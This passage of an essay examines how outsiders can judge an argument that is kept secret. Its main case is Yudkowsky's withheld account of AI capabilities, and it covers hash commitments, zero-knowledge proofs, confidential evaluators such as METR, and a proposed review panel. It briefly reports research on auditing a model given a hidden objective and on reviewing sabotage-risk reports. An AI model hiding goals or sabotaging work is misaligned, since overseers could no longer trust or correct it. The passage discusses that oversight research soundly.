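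Aumann gives an example much closer to the problem of undisclosed arguments. Two people estimate the chance that a coin's next toss will land heads, and both start out thinking every possible bias is equally likely. One tosses the coin four times, gets three heads and puts the chance at 2/3. The other gets one head in four tosses and puts it at 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, each may be inclined to trust their own estimate more.

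The number of tosses makes a big difference. If his 1/3 came from a single toss, the chance of heads given their combined evidence is 57%. If it came from four tosses, the chance is 50%, and if it came from a hundred, it is about 35%. His opinion should therefore lower her estimate by anything from 10 to 32 percentage points, depending on how many tosses he saw. Someone who hears Yudkowsky's estimate without his reasons is in her position, because they can't tell from the estimate alone how much evidence it rests on.

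Aumann also asked why people who respect each other still disagree. He answered that they may suspect each other of systematic biases rather than slips in arithmetic. His theorem covers only people who have perfect confidence in each other's reasoning. An outsider who wonders whether Yudkowsky has reasoned well doesn't meet that condition, so the theorem doesn't require them to agree with him.

Onlookers also can't tell from a debate who is being unreasonable. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove that any finite exchange of estimates, however strange it looks, could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people, unless one claims to be 100% certain and the other doesn't immediately agree. One person may never budge while the other's opinion swings up and down, as when an expert teaches a student. A speaker who never budges may therefore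 be an expert or merely stubborn.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky attacks what he calls modest epistemology, the view that you should rarely trust your own reasoning over that of recognized experts. He had believed that the Bank of Japan was badly damaging the Japanese economy by creating too little money, though he was not an economist and the bank employed many. The bank later changed course, and he thinks the results proved him right.

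He has also answered the objection that a crackpot could say the same thing. People who are dreaming often don't know it, but that doesn't mean people who are awake can't know they are awake. Likewise, someone with good reasons doesn't have to give up their conclusion just because someone with bad reasons would feel equally sure.

That is a reasonable defense of Yudkowsky's own confidence, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to share it. He can examine his reasons, while his listeners can see only that he is confident, and confident people are often wrong. The Bank of Japan example doesn't strengthen his case, because there he relied on economists whose public arguments anyone could read. If he is entitled to trust his own thinking over the bank's, then Ngo is entitled to trust his own over Yudkowsky's. A listener who followed Yudkowsky's advice about modesty would be less inclined to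 defer to him.

### Funding people without following them

One participant in the 2022 discussion addressed how donors can support secret work they cannot check, the problem that had troubled MIRI's former donor. The participant thought Yudkowsky had shown real understanding of alignment in his public writing, and that donors had then given him something like tenure. This seemed to the participant the best alternative to seeing the work.

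The participant proposed funding such people, whom they called "sorcerers", without trusting their opinions or taking instructions from them when these depend on secret work. Someone can be likely to do useful research within their own group without being a good choice to direct people outside it. The participant who had made the base-rate argument did not object to this kind of tenure, but thought that nobody should plan around a secret without a particular reason to think that it was important and that the person had it. Both accepted that someone can give evidence of a secret without revealing it.

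The difference between funding and following makes sense because the possible losses are so unequal. Suppose there's a 9.5% chance that someone has a sound argument. A $1 million grant to him breaks even if a sound argument would make the research worth about $10.5 million, and the donor can't lose more than the $1 million. Now suppose he tells 200 alignment researchers to abandon their projects for a reason he can't share. If he's right, he saves them from wasting their time, but there's a 90.5% chance that his argument is unsound and they would be stopping work for nothing.

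In practice, people find it hard to separate the two. The participant admitted that the proposal clashes with ordinary intuitions about status, since we tend to listen to people whom respected institutions pay. A foundation that funds secret work can reduce the problem by saying clearly that it hasn't evaluated the secret.

People sometimes defer without meaning to. After Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, a computer science student at MIT said the essay had persuaded two of a group of three friends not to work on AI or alignment. They reasoned that if he was right, the work was hopeless, and if he was wrong, the field was either slightly ridiculous or easy. One reply pointed out that the second half of this reasoning rejects Yudkowsky's view but still treats him as the spokesman for the whole field. Many researchers disagree with him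 and still think the problem is hard and worth working on. The reply advised the student to stop deferring and work out how they wanted to help.

### Acting on weak evidence when the stakes are high

Someone could object that this caution is misplaced when everyone's life may be at risk. A participant in the 2019 discussion argued that a 5% chance of having Lyme disease is enough reason to act, because treatment is cheap and the disease can be serious. By the same reasoning, a listener shouldn't wait for proof before taking precautions against AI.

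Even so, the public case is usually enough to justify the precautions. Suppose a precaution would prevent the catastrophe but do a twentieth as much harm itself. It is worth taking at any risk above 5%. The listener in the first example put the risk at 23% before the speaker refused to explain, so they should already have taken the precaution, and moving to 25.7% doesn't change the decision. The undisclosed argument would matter only for precautions that are worth taking at 25.7% but not at 23%.

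There is also a limit to how far high stakes can make up for weak evidence. In 2007, Yudkowsky himself gave the name "Pascal's mugging" to a puzzle about a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. If enormous stakes always outweighed tiny probabilities, you would have to pay, and the next stranger could name a bigger number. Yudkowsky doesn't think you should pay. The puzzle is a reason not to let a speaker settle the matter by describing how terrible the outcome would be. It is not a reason to ignore AI, because a 23% risk is far more probable than the mugger's threat.

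People who are optimistic about AI can also have undisclosed reasons. Staff at an AI company, for example, may know of unpublished test results that make them confident in its safety methods. A listener who raises their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by a few points when Yudkowsky declines to explain should be willing to lower it by a few points for these staff, if they seem equally able and sincere.

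The objection is strongest for precautions that help only if the undisclosed argument is sound. When the chance of soundness rises from 5% to 9.5%, the expected benefit of such a precaution nearly doubles, even though the overall risk has hardly changed. A listener who doesn't know the argument can't tell which precautions these are and has to take the speaker's word for it. Doing so may be sensible when the precaution is minor and easy to reverse, such as delaying a single experiment by a month. Shutting down a whole line of research is much harder to undo, so a listener should ask for better evidence than the speaker's word.

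## How can such a claim be checked without publishing it?

In the 2022 forum discussion about MIRI's secrecy, one participant listed three ways to give outsiders evidence of a secret without revealing it. The holder can demonstrate what the idea does, let a third party evaluate it in private, or publish other work that is impressive in the same way the secret is claimed to be. A successful demonstration shows that the idea works, and a private reader can judge whether an argument is sound, but good public work only suggests that its author is capable. Outsiders who want to know how long the holder has had the idea, whether anyone else would reach it, or whether it leads to predictions need other methods.

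### When the holder had the idea

If Yudkowsky published his list of what GPT-3 lacked tomorrow, readers couldn't tell which items he had in mind in 2021 and which he had added since. He could have avoided this with a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a string of characters of fixed length:

1. He writes each item in its own file and adds a long random number.
2. He runs each file through a public hash function such as SHA-3-512, which returns 128 characters.
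3. He posts the strings somewhere that other people will record the date, and keeps the files to himself.
4. When an item has become harmless, he releases its file, including the random number.
5. Anyone can run the file through the same function and compare the result with the old string.

Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string, so he couldn't swap in a better item later. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The random number stops readers from finding the text by hashing likely items, such as "long-term memory", until one matches.

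Scientists used to do something similar by hand. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he rearranged them into the Latin for his law of springs. A sealed deposit also works. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent the Academy of Sciences in Paris a sealed envelope about random motion. He died that June. When the academy opened the envelope in 2000, mathematicians found that he had anticipated part of a theory that Kiyosi Itô later made famous. The deposit established the date of his work, but for sixty years nobody could use the work or check it for mistakes.

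Anthropic posts hashes of the details of security flaws its AI models find in other people's software, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. Its ledger had 7,349 entries by November 2, 2026. Until Anthropic has told the people who maintain the software, outsiders see only the hash and a date. After telling them, Anthropic adds the flaw's severity, and it names the project and type of flaw once the disclosure period ends. The dates come from Anthropic's own records, and it warns that they can be earlier than the day it first listed the hash. Anyone who wants independent proof of when a hash was posted has to keep a dated copy of the page.

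A hash can't show that a flaw is real. Anthropic relies on six outside security firms to check that, and they had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed.

People can also cheat by committing to every possible answer. Someone facing ten yes-or-no questions could post 1,024 hashes, one for each combination of answers, and later reveal only the correct one. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries in its ledger, marked as withdrawn. Someone with a secret argument should likewise say how many files they have committed to, and eventually account for them all.

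### Whether the holder is competent

A researcher's public work is most useful for checking a claim when it closely resembles the work being withheld. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) describes finding a way to carry out quantum attacks on a common kind of encryption with a tenth of the resources. Gidney's team at Google announced the result without revealing the method. Gidney had published similar improvements before, so specialists had good reason to take the claim seriously.

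MIRI's paper on logical induction is less relevant to Yudkowsky's secret, because he claimed to know what real AI systems were missing. The closest public equivalent would be an explanation of why an existing system fails at a task, published before other researchers had figured it out, along with a fix that worked.

### Whether the idea works

In 1535 the Italian mathematician Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each set the other thirty problems. Fior had a secret method for solving one type of cubic equation, and all his problems were of that type. Tartaglia found his own method shortly before the deadline and solved all thirty within hours. Anyone could check his answers without learning how he had found them. For example, 2 is a solution to x³ + 6x = 20 because 8 + 12 = 20.

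A person can demonstrate a secret method without revealing it if the task is hard to do but easy to check. For example, someone with a secret training method could train a small AI model and let strangers test it on new problems. But if the model succeeded, developers would learn that a better method exists, which Bostrom pointed out can be hazardous in itself. The test also wouldn't show whether the model would stay aligned if it became much more capable.

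Google's team tried to get the benefits of a demonstration while revealing as little as possible. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects bitcoin and many other systems, and a large enough quantum computer could break it. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break it in a few minutes. Researchers had thought this would take about twenty times as many qubits. Gidney had wanted to publish the method, but others worried that some companies wouldn't replace their encryption in time. They compromised on a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why.

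Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers. A person can prove that the program ran correctly and returned 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's secret was a circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer. A public program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer, and counted the qubits and operations. A circuit that was wrong on one input in 1,000 would pass every test only about once in 8,300 tries.

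The proof covered one step, the addition of two points on the curve, which the attack repeats many times. The estimate of a few minutes also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which readers had to judge separately.

Two weeks later Trail of Bits, a security firm, forged a proof of a better result. Its circuit used almost six million of the most resource-intensive type of operation, but Google's program counted none of them because a bug let mislabeled operations run uncounted. Google fixed its code, and the bug did not affect its scientific claims. Anyone who relies on a zero-knowledge proof has to trust the program that does the checking, but that program is public, so outsiders could find the bug.

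Yudkowsky couldn't use this method for his argument. It requires a program that returns "pass" or "fail", and nobody can write one that checks whether an AI's alignment will generalize as far as its capabilities. He could perhaps translate the argument into formal logic and prove that his conclusion follows from some hidden premises, but readers would need to see the premises to judge whether they are true. One of those premises is his account of what makes a mind capable, which is the part he considers dangerous.

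### Whether anyone else would reach it

Within two months of Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, had read the team's earlier papers and built circuits that needed similar resources to the secret one, with slightly fewer of the resource-intensive operations. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a space-saving way to multiply numbers on a quantum computer, and multiplication was the most resource-intensive part of the secret circuit.

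The result is good evidence that the Google team hadn't made a mistake. It wasn't fully independent, since Schrottenloher built on the team's own papers and knew that a solution existed. Gidney thinks that knowing a solution exists can be enough to help someone find it. A public announcement, Gidney adds, also attracts more people to the problem and lets criminals learn whom to threaten. Gidney enjoyed the experiment but concluded that researchers should publish openly.

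A similar test could work for a withheld argument. Suppose Yudkowsky picks five missing abilities from a list of thirty candidates and seals his answer, and a researcher who has never discussed it with him picks five from the same list. They would have at least three in common by chance only about 2% of the time. A match would weaken the case for secrecy, since AI developers could probably make the same picks. It wouldn't prove the picks correct, because both people might have read the same essays.

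### Whether it leads to predictions

Someone who keeps a theory secret can still publish forecasts based on it. To be useful, the forecasts need dates and probabilities, and informed people who don't know the theory should answer the same questions. The questions should be ones on which the theory and its rivals disagree.

Suppose Yudkowsky gave a 70% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, and his rivals gave each a 50% chance. If 14 of them happened, that result would be about five times as probable on his numbers as on theirs. If only 10 happened, that result would be almost six times as probable on theirs. The forecasts would have to cover alignment as well as capabilities.

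Some forecasts would give away the idea. For example, "A model trained in this way will suddenly learn to plan" nearly tells readers how to build one. The holder could publish a hash of such forecasts and reveal them later. A bigger problem is that the theory might predict nothing testable for years. Yudkowsky and Soares say the threshold could be one larger model or a decade of research away, which is compatible with almost anything that happens next year.

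### Whether the argument is sound

Somebody has to read an argument about the future to judge it. Some AI companies now let outsiders examine confidential evidence about their systems. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It announced in October 2026 that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access" instead. The team has six people, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

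METR spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence removed, so readers know how heavily the conclusion depends on METR's judgment, but they can't check that judgment.

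Some earlier reviews also relied on confidential material. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could see more of the companies' confidential information for itself than earlier outside evaluators had, and it had more freedom over what it wrote. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. An evaluator who has both can judge whether the redactions hide anything important.

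A confidential reader can also catch a public summary that is more reassuring than the private text. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but hadn't yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR calculated from private figures that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

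Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, requesting a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that will read it in confidence. He's right that publishing the assessment is different from sharing it confidentially, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

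In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve METR's post about the evaluation. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, including Transluce and Apollo Research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

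The terms appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and in a statement by Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | The whole post needed its approval | That OpenAI had to approve the post |
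| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable; staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How the limits affect its conclusions |

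Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, which gives OpenAI some influence over who judges it. But Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers won't be the only people who see what they removed.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke its access at any time. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also disclosed that one member of its team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. These are good reasons to want other readers too, although METR's ties didn't stop it from disagreeing with Anthropic about the warning threshold.

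### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

British courts have a role that METR's arrangement lacks, the special advocate. When the government relies on secret intelligence against someone, a judge can hear it in closed proceedings, without that person or their own lawyers. The special advocate, a security-cleared barrister, sees the evidence and argues on the person's behalf. From then on, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission, and so may never learn that the person had an innocent explanation for, say, a suspicious meeting.

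In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. It ruled that suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. Lawyers call the summary given to suspects a "gist". Two years later, in another case, Lord Kerr of the Supreme Court warned that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead".

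Reviewers of a withheld argument may also miss objections that outsiders could raise. Ngo might know of a fact about chimpanzees that defeats Yudkowsky's explanation, but he can't raise it unless he knows roughly what the explanation is. Reviewers should therefore publish the gist of the argument and assign someone to attack it. That person could keep collecting objections from outsiders even when the answers have to stay private.

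Secrecy can also harm the judgment of people who never see the secret. A member of the effective altruism biosecurity community, which tries to prevent catastrophic pandemics, complained that senior people disagreed about what was too dangerous to discuss and couldn't easily explain where they drew the line. Junior members deferred to them and fixated on a few approved ideas. A researcher called these ideas a "gospel" and was tired of being asked about working on protective equipment or germicidal ultraviolet light.

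Protective equipment illustrates the difficulty. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion at $500 each and last about five years. To decide whether that is worthwhile, people need to know which threats would make ordinary masks inadequate, but advocates are reluctant to describe those threats. A sympathetic professor couldn't understand how the community expected to solve a problem without discussing its nature.

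A grantmaker in the field replied that information hazards were only part of the problem. People also said little because writing takes time and because they worried about donors and public relations, which seemed easier to fix. As the complaint noted, AI alignment has a much livelier public debate, but the team that Soares mentored had similar trouble and heard an outside researcher's objections only near the end.

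### A review of a withheld argument

Suppose Yudkowsky agreed to let others examine his account of why capabilities generalize. The review could work like this:

1. He writes out the whole argument, posts a hash of it, and publishes a gist. The gist gives his conclusion, the premises that are safe to state, and a rough description of what is missing.
2. He picks two readers, a prominent critic picks two, and those four pick two more. At least one of the six has trained large AI models, and at least one studies human evolution. One of the critic's choices acts as the advocate against the argument. None of them works for an AI developer or depends on MIRI for money.
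3. Before reading, each reader publishes a probability for the same few claims, such as "AI capabilities will jump abruptly" and "alignment will not keep up".
4. They read the argument, search the literature for its main ideas, and question Yudkowsky in writing. The advocate passes on objections from the public.
5. Before discussing the argument with the others, each reader writes a verdict. It gives new probabilities, names the weakest premise, and says whether the secret part is already public and whether it is dangerous enough to withhold.

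Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Specific claims matter here because a reader might accept the account of capabilities but find the argument about goals weak.

The readers should publish their verdicts separately, under their own names, instead of negotiating a joint statement. An average of 50% could mean that all six are unsure, or that three are nearly certain the argument is right and three are nearly certain it is wrong. Yudkowsky could ask for dangerous details to be removed, but someone independent of both sides should decide whether to remove them. The readers should always be free to say how much they had to remove and whether it affected their verdicts, as METR could.

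Outsiders should consider an abrupt jump more likely if the skeptical readers become much more confident in one after reading the argument and cite the same premise as the reason. They should consider the argument less likely to be sound if sympathetic readers say that the hidden part adds nothing, or if several readers find the same hole. A sound argument still shouldn't change outsiders' views much if it repeats public arguments they have already read. If the readers find that the secret is harmless or has been in the literature for years, Yudkowsky could publish it for everyone else to judge.

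#### Leaks

If each of the six readers has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, all of them will keep it about 94% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, that drops to 74%. Yudkowsky could improve the odds by having them read a paper copy in his office, or by showing the most sensitive pages to only two of them.

The readers also need to agree in advance on what would release them from their promise. In 1539 Tartaglia told Gerolamo Cardano his method for solving cubic equations after Cardano swore not to publish it. Cardano later learned that Scipione del Ferro had discovered the method before Tartaglia, and he published it in 1545, crediting both. This infuriated Tartaglia, and a clear rule about independent discovery might have prevented the quarrel.

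Developers would learn from a favorable verdict that the secret was worth looking for. For a new and specific training method, that might be a good reason not to hold a review. But Yudkowsky's list is more than five years old, and AI developers already know that he thinks something important separates humans from chimpanzees, so they would learn little from a verdict.

#### Reviewers chosen for sympathy

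If Yudkowsky chose all the readers, they would probably approve, and outsiders would learn very little. Suppose a sympathetic reader would endorse a sound argument 95% of the time and an unsound one 70% of the time, while a skeptic would endorse a sound one 50% of the time and an unsound one 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4 for the sympathizer's endorsement and 10 for the skeptic's. Endorsements from seven sympathizers would together be weaker evidence than one from a skeptic, even if the seven reached their opinions independently.

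A rejection is stronger evidence when it comes from a sympathizer than from a skeptic. A skeptic would be about half as likely to reject a sound argument as an unsound one, but a sympathizer would be only a sixth as likely. Readers chosen by Yudkowsky are therefore useful members of the panel, because outsiders should take a rejection from one of them seriously. Critics can also stack a panel by choosing someone who would reject any argument. The probabilities that readers publish beforehand help expose this, because evidence can't persuade someone who gives the claim no chance.

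#### Convictions that cannot be written down

Readers can't review Yudkowsky's feel for how minds steer towards goals, because he doesn't know how to write it down. They can still check his predictions and how well he judges new cases. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave an AI model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. Researchers could give Yudkowsky a similar test with safety methods. They would pick 20 methods that had worked on current models and 20 that had failed, all from their own unpublished tests, and ask him which ones had failed.

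Someone guessing at random would get 32 or more right about once in 11,000 attempts. But random guessing is too easy a standard, so the researchers should give the same cases to people who know the models as well as he does but don't share his outlook. If those people also got 32 right, his intuition would have added nothing to ordinary expertise. Even if he did far better than them, the result would apply mainly to models like the ones in the test, and a superintelligence might be very different.

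If he scored well, the researchers could also ask him about the cases that he got right and the others got wrong, as Kahneman and Klein describe researchers doing with the nurses who spotted infections early.
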